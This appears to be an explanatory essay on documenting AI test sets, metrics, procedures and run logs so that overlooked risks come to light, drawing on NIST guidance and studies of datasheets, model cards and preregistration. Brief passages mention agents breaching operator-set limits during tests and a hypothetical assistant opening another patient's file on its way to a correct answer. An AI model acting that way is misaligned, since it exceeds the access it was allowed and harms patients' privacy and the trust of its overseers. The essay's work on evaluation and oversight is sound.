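# Documenting test sets, metrics and measurement processes to find overlooked AI risks

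## What it means to document an AI measurement

Documenting an AI measurement means keeping a written record of what someone tested an AI system on, how they scored it, which steps they followed and what happened during the test. Companies, hospitals and governments use such tests to decide whether a system is fit for a job or to choose between systems. The people who make those decisions seldom watch the test. They get its result, often as a single number, which can be accurate and still leave out a fact that would have changed their decision.

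Advocates of documentation expect that a fuller record will let other people repeat and check a test, and that a careful reader may notice a danger the evaluators missed. The first benefit is almost self-evident, since nobody can repeat a test without knowing what it was. The second needs evidence, because it depends on how people and organisations behave.

### The parts of a record

Evaluators start from a *test set*, which is the questions, cases or tasks they give the system, along with the expected answers if there are any. For a chatbot, the test set may be exam questions, and for software that detects faces, it is a collection of photographs. For an agent, an AI system that acts on its own through software tools, it may be a list of jobs such as repairing a faulty program. Some tasks, such as writing a letter to a patient, have no answer key, so someone has to judge the result.

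A *metric* is the rule that turns the system's results on the test set into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of questions that the system gets right. The same name can refer to different rules. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, keeps an online catalogue of AI metrics with two entries under "attack success rate". One is the fraction of cases in which an attacker correctly works out someone's identity or private attributes, and the other is the percentage of deliberately altered inputs that a system misclassifies. The catalogue also lists "compliance rate", the share of requests that a model goes along with. A developer wants that rate near zero if the test set consists of requests for help with fraud, but near 100% if it consists of ordinary office work. A reader therefore needs both the exact rule and the test set to interpret a result.

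The *evaluation procedure* is all the steps and settings evaluators use to run and score the test. It includes the version of the model, the wording of its instructions, the tools it could use, the number of attempts it had, and the person or program that marked the answers. Two teams using the same test set and metric can get different scores if only one lets the model search the web.

A *run log*, or transcript, is the stored record of one test run: the inputs, the outputs, any actions the system took, errors, and the scoring decisions. It records what happened during the run, whereas the procedure describes how the run was supposed to go. For example, an evaluator can write in the procedure that the model had a search tool, but a reader has to check the log to find out whether the model used it.

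All of this together is the *measurement record*, which is everything an organisation keeps about an evaluation, published or not. The *evaluation report* is the part it writes up and shares with others, such as customers, regulators or the public. A company may hold thousands of pages of logs and publish only a two-page summary, and it may have good reasons for doing so. But if the report mentions no dangerous errors, someone who has only the report cannot tell whether the evaluators found none, never looked, or found some and left them out.

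An *overlooked risk* is a possible harm that the evaluators did not identify, or identified but did not measure, before relying on the results. The harm need not have happened. If an evaluator rereads old logs a year after the system went into use and discovers a risk before anyone is hurt, that risk was still overlooked.

### A score of 96%

Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. Evaluators ask it 500 test questions and it gets 480 right, an accuracy of 96%. The hospital's risk manager, who advises on whether and how to use the assistant, receives only the 96% figure.

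It sounds like a good score, and it may be one. From the figure alone, though, the risk manager cannot work out:

- which medicines and which patients the 500 questions were about, who wrote them, and whether they resemble what people at this hospital ask;
- whether the 20 wrong answers were small slips or could have killed someone, and whether they had anything in common;
- what counted as "right" (would an answer with the correct dose and a missing warning have passed?) and who did the marking;
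- how much the score would move with a different 500 questions, or with the same 500 on another day;
- which version of the assistant the evaluators tested, with what instructions and reference works, and whether the hospital is using the same version now;
- whether the test questions were already in the material on which the developer trained the model, in which case the assistant may have been remembering answers;
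- what the assistant did on the way to its answers, including the 480 correct ones.

The evaluators might be able to answer all of these questions from memory. But if they did not write the answers down, the risk manager has to find the evaluators, who may have left or may misremember.

### Data statements, datasheets and model cards

The usual forms of AI documentation go back to three proposals published in 2018. The first two were about data, and only the third was about test results.

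*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes a way to document collections of text and speech. Developers often use language from one population to build technology for another, and the product then handles its users' way of speaking badly. A data statement describes whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it, so that anyone who later uses the dataset can spot the mismatch. Bender and Friedman expected data statements to lead to more precise claims about how far research results generalise, and to "protect companies from public embarrassment". The second argument may be more persuasive inside a company.

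The second proposal, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), borrows a practice from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It proposes a similar sheet for every dataset, including those that evaluators use for testing. The dataset's creators answer questions in seven groups: why they made it, what is in it, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what others should and should not use it for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. The creators state, for example, whether the dataset is a sample, and if so, of what, and whether it contains known errors. They should read all the questions before they collect any data, and should not automate the answers, because the datasheet is partly meant to make them think while they can still change their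 plans.

When Gebru and colleagues took their questions to product teams at two large US technology companies, they found that the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so they spread them among the other sections. They also acknowledged that dataset creators cannot foresee every use or misuse, and that a datasheet does not prove that a dataset has *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. They added in a parenthesis that a datasheet may contain enough information to expose a lack of construct validity, which is an early version of the idea that a plain description of a test can reveal its faults.

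The third proposal, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), moved from documenting data to documenting models, and so to test results. It described a record of one or two pages to accompany a released model. In this record, the developer states what the model is for, which metrics and test data the developer chose and why, and how the model performed for different groups of people and under different conditions. Results broken down in this way, instead of given as one average, are called *disaggregated*. The proposal was a response to a series of failures that were discovered only after release, when the people affected complained. One of them, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face.

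Mitchell and colleagues wrote an example card for a program that rates how toxic an online comment is. The card breaks down the program's results and clearly shows that the first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that the fifth version did much better. The example is a good illustration, but it is rather weak evidence that cards uncover overlooked problems, because users had already reported the problem with the first version and the card's writers knew where to look. They suggested only that routine cards might help teams find such biases earlier. They also conceded that a card's value depends on its writer's integrity, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They therefore wanted outside audits and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail, to be used alongside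 cards.

Datasheets and model cards both became popular. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the datasheet and model card papers have each been cited more than 2,000 times, and that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, has adopted model cards. Citation counts reflect how many researchers know about the forms, but not how well people fill them in.

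### MEASURE 2.1

In January 2023 the US government turned the same idea into official advice. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It has four parts, or "functions", which Winters and Fergusson (2023) summarise in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group. *Govern* covers top-level policy and organisational culture, *map* covers the context in which risks and benefits arise, *measure* covers assessing and quantifying risks, and *manage* covers the steps an organisation takes to reduce them. Under each function, NIST lists numbered outcomes for an organisation to aim at.

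An organisation achieves outcome MEASURE 2.1 when it has documented the "test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used" in test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which covers all forms of AI testing. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the online Playbook that accompanies the framework, points to datasheets and model cards as existing good practice. It also advises organisations to check regularly whether their documentation tools are effective and to update them. All of this is voluntary, and NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety".

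In its two-sentence rationale for MEASURE 2.1, NIST says that documentation lays the foundation for a valid and reliable measurement process, and that it "enables repeatability and consistency, and can enhance AI risk management decisions". The claim about decisions is weaker, since NIST says only that documentation "can" enhance them. NIST gives no evidence for these claims. The reading list under the outcome includes the papers on data statements and model cards, an engineering standard for verification and validation, and the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on the risks of models in banking, but NIST cites none of them for a finding that organisations with better records went on to make better decisions. NIST also doesn't claim in this rationale that documentation brings overlooked risks to light, though it is natural for readers to hope so.

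NIST is revising the framework, so the wording or numbering of MEASURE 2.1 may change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which MEASURE 2.1 mentions. NIST will update the Playbook after the framework. In the meantime, it has continued to add to the existing framework, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a companion guide for operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

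On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. In US documents, the new term does not mean machines cleverer than people. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, for example, traces the agency's work on "SI" back to the automated fingerprint systems of the late 1960s. The framework has so far kept its old name, even on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's long-standing AI topic page under a new title.

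The newest US guidance is relevant to the logs of individual runs, which MEASURE 2.1 does not mention by name. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST issued in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The guidance concerns incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator set, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. If an agent does this during a test but still completes the task, a metric that counts only completed tasks will record a success.

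## Why a written record could reveal risks that a score misses

The claim that a record brings overlooked risks to light rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Some risks show only in details that a headline score discards.
2. A measurement record preserves those details.
3. Someone compares the record with the way people will use the system.
4. What that person finds can still change a decision.

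Keeping a record can reveal a risk that the evaluators overlooked, early enough to matter, if, and only if, all four premises hold. This makes the argument more fragile than it looks. Even if each premise had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 41% of the time.

### The four premises and their objections

The hospital assistant that got 480 of 500 questions right would score 96% whichever 20 questions it got wrong. The errors might be scattered and trivial, or 15 of them might be among 25 questions about children's doses. In that case, the assistant would have answered only 40% of the questions about children's doses correctly, compared with 99% of the rest.

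Better metrics could also reveal such risks, without more paperwork. Evaluators could report the children's questions separately, or count one fatal error as a hundred small ones, so that a busy risk manager could see the important fact in a single line. But many evaluators have not done this. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers on language and image processing from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. Most of the common metrics were rather insensitive to the type of error. Accuracy, for example, counts a false alarm and a missed case equally. The papers rarely broke down their results, and they typically included neither examples of what a model did nor an analysis of its errors.

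But a better metric can replace the record only if someone already knows which errors to count. The team has to suspect that children's doses are a weak spot before it reports them separately, and reading the wrong answers is a good way to form that suspicion. If the team has kept the answers, it can also apply the new metric to the old test without running the test again.

The people who write a record may include only what they have already thought of. If nobody on the team thought about children, nobody will write "we did not test children". For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer questions from a datasheet, and concluded that current approaches to documenting data were largely "ad hoc and myopic". Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*,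 compared AI ethics guidelines with model cards and found that developers write mostly about what a model can do and how reliable it is, and overlook fairness, explainability and user autonomy. Outsiders can't easily fill the gaps later. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 publications on the flaws of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and reported that it is often difficult to trace who made the test data, when and how.

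Two things weaken this objection without removing it. First, a form with fixed questions can get authors to write about matters they would not have raised otherwise, and *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites earlier research in which the format of a report influenced what people recorded. Second, much of a measurement record consists of test questions, raw answers and logs rather than opinions about risk. These go into the file whole, including facts whose importance the team missed. If the file shows that all 500 questions came from the adult wards, a children's doctor can spot a gap that the team overlooked.

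A written record can reveal a mismatch between a model's data and its conditions of use only if someone who knows those conditions reads it. Gebru and colleagues warned that a model is unlikely to work well where the conditions of use don't match the data used to train or evaluate it. A plausible objection is that records go unread. This is partly because they are too long, which can be fixed. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) gave 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public either a short illustrated card or a full impact assessment report about a proposed AI system, and asked them to write an email supporting or opposing the system. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

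A card also leaves out details, though fewer than a score does, so it works best as an introduction to the full record. These participants read the documents because their task in the study required it. A hospital would still need to assign someone to read the record.

The remaining objection is that people who do read the record may take false comfort from it. A manager might see a thick file, assume that experts have dealt with the risks, and approve the system with fewer questions than before. This is the most serious of the four objections because the record then does harm, whereas an unread or incomplete one may just achieve nothing. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that publishes guidance on documentation, warns that documentation could lead to overconfidence and misuse if authors fail to account for known imperfections in their data.

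*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two AI models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts. They chose first from brief descriptions, then again after reading about a past incident and looking at risk documents for both models. Each participant did this with ordinary model cards and with reports from RiskRAG, a program that assembles likely risks from other models' cards and records of real incidents. Developers and designers named more risks when explaining their choice with the RiskRAG reports than with the ordinary cards. Media professionals also did somewhat better, but not by enough to rule out chance. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either kind of document. Many also changed their choice, including 82% of developers with the RiskRAG reports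 and 76% with the ordinary cards.

So documents can make people more careful. It is unclear how much of the effect came from the documents here, because everyone had also just read about a real failure, such as software that labelled a Black couple as gorillas. The documents also named the risks, which a raw test record does not do. A file full of successful results might well make readers less careful. The best protection is probably to make gaps as visible as results, for instance by requiring authors to write "not tested" where they would otherwise leave out the line. It also helps if readers can do more than accept or reject the whole system. A hospital that learns about the children's doses can keep the assistant for adult wards, provided it learns this before training the children's nurses to rely on it.

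### Six ways to overlook a risk

How much a written record helps depends on why the evaluators missed the risk. The table groups the possible reasons, using the hospital assistant as the example.

| How the evaluators missed it | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The case is absent from the test set | No question is about children | A description of the test set: its sources, what it covers and what its creators excluded |
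| The case disappears in an average | 15 of the 25 children's questions went wrong, and the score is still 96% | Disaggregated results, or the result for each question with labels for sorting |
| The metric is wrong for the purpose | An answer with the right dose and a missing warning counts as correct | The exact scoring rule, with examples of scored answers |
| The test conditions are unlike real use | Evaluators typed full questions, but nurses dictate fragments | The evaluation procedure, with its settings, tools and versions |
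| It happened during the run, but nobody scored it | The assistant opened another patient's file on its way to a correct answer | Run logs |
| The evaluators knew of it and never measured it | A pharmacist raised drug interactions, and the team ran out of time | A list of the risks the team considered, with its reasons for leaving any out |

One risk can fit several rows, and no single kind of record covers every row. Even a perfect description of the test set leaves out what the assistant did during the run. Logs can record that, but however complete they are, they won't reveal a case missing from the test set.

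The rows also differ in how much knowledge and effort the reader needs. If the questions are labelled by the patient's age, anyone with a spreadsheet can find a weakness hidden by an average, even without suspecting it beforehand. To find a case that is missing from the test set, the reader has to compare the description of the test with their own knowledge of the ward, because nothing in the file points to the problem. Unscored events are in the record, but the evidence may be a few lines among thousands of pages, which is how developers in 2026 could still find incidents in evaluation logs they had held for months.

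A risk that evaluators knew about but didn't measure should be the easiest to write down, since it takes one sentence. But it is also the risk they have most reason to leave out, because after an accident, a signed list of untested dangers would show that they had known about them.

### Three thought experiments

Suppose two teams test two different assistants, and both assistants score 96%. One team keeps its run logs and the other deletes them. When the hospital chooses an assistant, nobody has read the logs, so the hospital knows equally much about both assistants, and neither is safer because of the logs. Six months later, a nurse reports that assistants of this kind sometimes confuse two medicines with similar names. The team with logs can search all 500 runs for this mistake that afternoon. The other team has to repeat the test, if the developer still offers that version of the model.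 Keeping logs takes some storage, and it lets a team answer questions that nobody asked at the time of the test, but it is useful only if somebody asks them later.

Writing a record by hand can reveal a risk even if nobody reads the result, because the writer may notice a problem while answering a question. Gebru and colleagues wanted people to fill in datasheets by hand for this reason. Logs that software saves automatically do not have this benefit, so they reveal risks only when somebody looks at them.

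Finally, even a record that lists only what the evaluators measured can reveal risks they did not measure, because a complete list of what a team did also implies what it did not do. If all 500 questions on the list are about adults, a children's nurse can see that none are about children. This works only if the list is specific ("500 questions about medicines" would not be enough) and if the reader already has the missing thing in mind. If neither the evaluators nor anyone at the hospital has heard that text hidden in a document can make a language model follow a stranger's instructions, the record will contain no such attacks, and nobody who reads it will notice that they are missing.

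### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), includes a small experiment with datasheets that bears on how often readers make such inferences in practice. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers and students an imaginary job for a chain of jewellery stores that wanted software to detect faces in its stores and, later, to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The participants had about 25 minutes to look through 171 photographs and plan whether and how to use them, thinking aloud as they worked. Boyd had deliberately skewed the photographs so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet about the photographs. Boyd asked about ethics only at the end of an interview afterwards.

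Of the 11 participants with a datasheet, 7 raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with 4 of the 12 who had no datasheet. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet, though Boyd had worried that people would not. The participant who left it unopened never named a problem, even when Boyd asked directly.

These numbers are small, and if the datasheet made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. The participants' comments are more informative than the count. Reading the datasheet led participants to notice a problem on six occasions, half of them while reading about something technical, such as how the creators had selected the photographs. One participant read that every photograph contained at least one face, and wondered how the creators had checked. If they had used face detection software, the collection might include only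 faces that such software already recognised easily. The datasheet acknowledged two ethical problems, the skewed demographics and the lack of consent from the people pictured, but not this one. The participant worked it out from a routine fact that Boyd had recorded, as readers must do if records are to expose risks that their writers did not flag.

Another participant skimmed the datasheet, saying several times that they did not care about this or that section. Then they reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the impact on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Leaving the question out of the datasheet could not have prompted that reaction. The datasheet also gave a little false comfort. The participant who asked about face detection took its existence as a sign that people had already discussed some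 of the concerns, though they kept reading critically.

All 12 participants without a datasheet named at least one problem by the end of the interview. They evidently knew enough to do so when asked simple questions, so a standing question at a team meeting might provide some of the datasheet's benefit with less effort. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. The exercise used planted problems and a datasheet describing training data. Boyd did not test whether reading the record of an evaluation helps people find dangers in a finished system.

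### Preregistration in medicine and psychology

More evidence exists about *preregistration*, a different kind of record in which researchers commit to a plan before they collect any data. They state what they expect, what they will measure, which cases they will exclude and how they will analyse the results, then file the plan with a date stamp. Readers can then check whether the researchers reported what they set out to measure. Without a plan, researchers can measure 20 outcomes and report the one that came out well. If a treatment does nothing and each of 20 independent outcomes has a 5% chance of looking significant anyway, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

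Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute that tested drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered none of the earlier trials before publication, but they had registered all of the later ones on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where they had to name their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Had the researchers not named a main outcome in advance, they might have presented a few of those measures as the main outcome instead.

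Kaplan and Irvin stated that their study could not show that registration caused the change. They ruled out one rival explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. They could not rule out others. Ordinary heart care improved over the same years, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials.

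In psychology, some papers are *registered reports*, for which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Registered reports do not seem to be weaker work. In an experiment described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022), 353 researchers rated them as more rigorous than ordinary papers on similar topics, and no less novel. Still, researchers choose the format and may prefer it for hypotheses they are less sure of, so the written plan may not explain the whole gap.

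Filing a plan alone seems to achieve less. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) compared preregistered psychology studies with similar studies without preregistration, and found that the preregistered ones had no lower share of positive results. They did have larger samples, and the researchers had more often calculated how large a sample they needed. In medicine, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (2009) found that reports of registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the new drug as often as reports of unregistered ones.

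One explanation for these mixed results is that a plan makes a difference when someone with the power to act on it reads it. Reviewers of a registered report read the plan before there are results and can demand changes, whereas an ordinary preregistration may sit in a database without anyone comparing it with the paper that follows. This explanation would fit the premise about readers, but the studies also differ in other ways, and none isolates the effect of having a reader.

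Only part of this evidence carries over to AI. The studies are mostly about researchers overstating benefits, not discovering unsuspected harms. A plan can list only what people already intend to examine, so a test set will still leave out children if nobody thought of them. But a plan does make it harder to quietly drop an unwelcome measurement or pick a flattering metric after seeing the results. AI developers face the same temptation as drug researchers, since a good score helps sell a product. They also have far more opportunity, because they can often repeat a test in an afternoon, while a heart trial takes years.

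### Preregistering AI experiments

Ordinary preregistration protects readers only if the data does not exist yet, so the ease of repeating AI tests undermines it. A researcher can try a hundred prompts on a released model and then "preregister" the best one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that another team may then run the winning prompt and get similar results, making the finding look reproducible. (P-hacking is the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result.) A record of only the final settings would therefore pass a check for repeatability and still mislead readers.

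They propose preregistering the whole experiment and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody can have tried in advance. They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before the public had chatbots, were AI-written. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary was lower in calories. The second day was lower about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. Combinations that produced a false finding on one model failed to produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They then preregistered their own experiment, and 6 of 7 such combinations failed to produce a false finding on the next eligible model.

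The remedy would have left roughly a quarter of the manipulated results in the main comparison in place. It also suits research that uses a model as a measuring instrument better than it suits a hospital that has to decide about one existing model.

For an existing model, evaluators can at least record what they tried. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires researchers to disclose how many versions of the prompt they explored, which models they tried during development, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting AI tests, includes a question about whether a test's developers publicly registered its design before building it. Preregistration is voluntary, since the venues that publish AI research do not require it, according to *Reproducibility* (2025).

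*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) audits how AI evaluations rank models. Its plan was frozen on 3 October 2026 with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint, a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, and later changes were recorded in a dated list. For one part of the study, the paper discloses that three training runs came before the freeze and ten after it, so a reader who distrusts the first three knows which ones to set aside.

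## Recording the test data: who and what was tested, and what was left out

The table lists the details worth recording about a test set, with entries that the hospital assistant's evaluators might write.

| Field | Example entry | Risk that stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date | Two pharmacists wrote 380 questions in March 2025 and copied 120 from a public website | The answers predate a new medicine or a changed dose |
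| Sampling | The pharmacists chose what to ask, and nobody collected real questions from the wards | Questions that nurses ask every day are rare in the test |
| Languages and groups | 450 questions in English, 50 in Spanish | The assistant does badly for one group |
| Labelling | The pharmacists wrote the answers separately and disagreed on 31 | The "right" answer is one person's opinion |
| Splits | The team adjusted the assistant's instructions on 100 other questions | The team tuned the assistant to the test |
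| Known errors | Four answers rely on an outdated leaflet | The assistant loses marks for being right, or gains them for repeating a mistake |
| Overlap with training data | Not checked for the 120 questions from the website | The assistant remembers answers it could not work out |
| Exclusions | The team dropped 35 questions that came with photographs of handwritten charts | The assistant fails on the cases the team removed |

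Splits are the parts of a divided dataset, usually one for training a model, one for adjusting it and one for the final test. It is easy to divide data badly. If a hospital has four X-rays of each patient and divides the images at random, many patients end up in both the training and test splits, and a model can score well by recognising patients instead of disease. Readers can't detect this problem from the score, but they can if the documentation says the data was divided by image.

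### An average error of 4%

Suppose the assistant made 10 of its 20 errors on the 450 English questions and the other 10 on the 50 Spanish ones. Its overall error rate is 4%, but the rate is 2.2% in English and 20% in Spanish. The overall rate is close to the English rate because nine in ten questions are in English.

At a clinic where patients ask 40% of their questions in Spanish, the same assistant would get about 9.3% wrong (0.6 × 2.2% + 0.4 × 20%). The clinic's risk manager needs both error rates and a good idea of who uses the clinic to work this out. NIST advises organisations to analyse how the actual population of users differs from the intended one.

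All of this requires the file to show the language of each question. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* likewise says that evaluators working with tissue images can test a system on separate patient groups or scanner types only if they have kept a record of which group and scanner type each image came from.

The record should also give the size of each group, because small groups produce unreliable rates. This uncertainty is usually reported as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. For 10 errors in 50 Spanish questions, the interval is about 11% to 33%, compared with 1.2% to 4.0% for English. The difference between the languages is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the hospital can't tell whether Spanish speakers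 get a wrong answer one time in nine or one time in three.

One error in five questions is an error rate of 20%, but the confidence interval runs from 4% to 62%, which is too wide to be of much use. Even zero errors in 50 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to 7%. If a report states "we found no problems in Spanish" without giving the number of questions, readers can't judge how strong the evidence is.

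### Faces and X-rays

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that an average score can hide errors on a small group. It tested three commercial programs that label faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined the test sets that other researchers were using. One of these, IJB-A, contained photographs of 500 public figures, and its creators had set out to make it geographically diverse. When Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the skin types, they found that 79.6% of the people were lighter-skinned and only 4.4%, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women. A program could have misclassified all 22 and still scored 95.6%. A reader of a datasheet could have noticed this risk from a count of people by skin type and gender, but not from the description "geographically diverse".

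Buolamwini and Gebru then made their own test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of it. Three people labelled the photographs, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The programs classified between 87.9% and 93.7% of all the faces correctly, but they misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Results by sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem. IBM's program misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

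The African photographs tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru knew the source of every photograph, so they could separately check the South African ones, which had comparable resolution. The gap remained, and Microsoft's program made errors only on darker-skinned women in those photographs.

Buolamwini and Gebru had to add the skin type labels themselves, so accurately recording the existing labels would not have been enough. Buolamwini had good reason to look at skin type because of her own experience with face recognition. In medicine, the group that matters can be one that nobody has thought to label.

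Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model trained to recognise 14 conditions on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. One condition was pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest collapses a lung. They scored the model by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.87 for pneumothorax, in line with published results.

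A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it had missed showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain and recalculated the score, which was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly measured how well the model did on patients whom doctors had already treated. A hospital would want the software for untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

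The same study looked at a hip fracture model that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The test set had just 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% figure is uncertain, but these are also the fractures a tired doctor is most likely to miss.

### Police face searches in the UK

British police use software to compare photographs of unknown people with about 19 million pictures taken in custody. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), which accompanied an independent test of the software in December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran the test and describes the data in detail in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

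The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers to search roughly 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. In 3,914 of the searches, the person was not in the database, so any match was false. The software returns a match only if the similarity score exceeds a threshold that the operator can set. The table shows how often the software found the right person when that person was in the database, and how often it returned a false match when they were not.

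| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.8 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The Home Office's summary gives neither the threshold police use nor any false match rates. It reports that at the police's setting the software found the right person in over 99% of searches, and that "in a limited set of circumstances" it was more likely to include some groups incorrectly. A reader with both documents can estimate the threshold. At 0.85 and 0.9, the software found the right person less than 98% of the time. If the Home Office took its figure from these tests, the police were using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the false matches occurred.

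The journalists Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on internal documents, that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024. The chiefs raised the threshold for a possible match, and the share of searches that produced one fell from 56% to 14%. They reversed the decision a month later, after police forces complained of getting fewer leads. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use.

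In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only about seven percentage points, so a fall from 56% to 14% looks surprisingly steep. Some of the lost matches were probably false. Another likely reason is that the test images, as the laboratory recorded, were generally sharp and well posed, while police often submit stills from security cameras and doorbells. The laboratory warned that image quality might require a different threshold. The table is therefore good evidence that the software treats groups differently, but weaker evidence of how often it errs in police work.

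Group sizes also help readers judge how precise the results are. Sixty of the volunteers were Black women, and the laboratory gives their false match rate as 9.9% with a standard error of 2.6 points, which puts the true rate between about 5% and 15%. This group had roughly 590 searches, nearly ten per volunteer. If the searches had been independent, the standard error would have been only about 1.2 points, but searches using photographs of the same woman tend to succeed or fail together. A record that gave only the number of searches would make the result look about twice as precise as it is.

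The laboratory disclosed that it excluded comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whom such software is known to have difficulty telling apart. Its list of volunteers also includes 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, but it reported results by ethnicity only for the Asian, Black and White groups, which it chose because they are the largest in the population and in arrest records. Readers can see from the list that nobody knows how well the software works for people of mixed or other ethnicity.

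But the people who might have asked about this did not have the findings for more than a year. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

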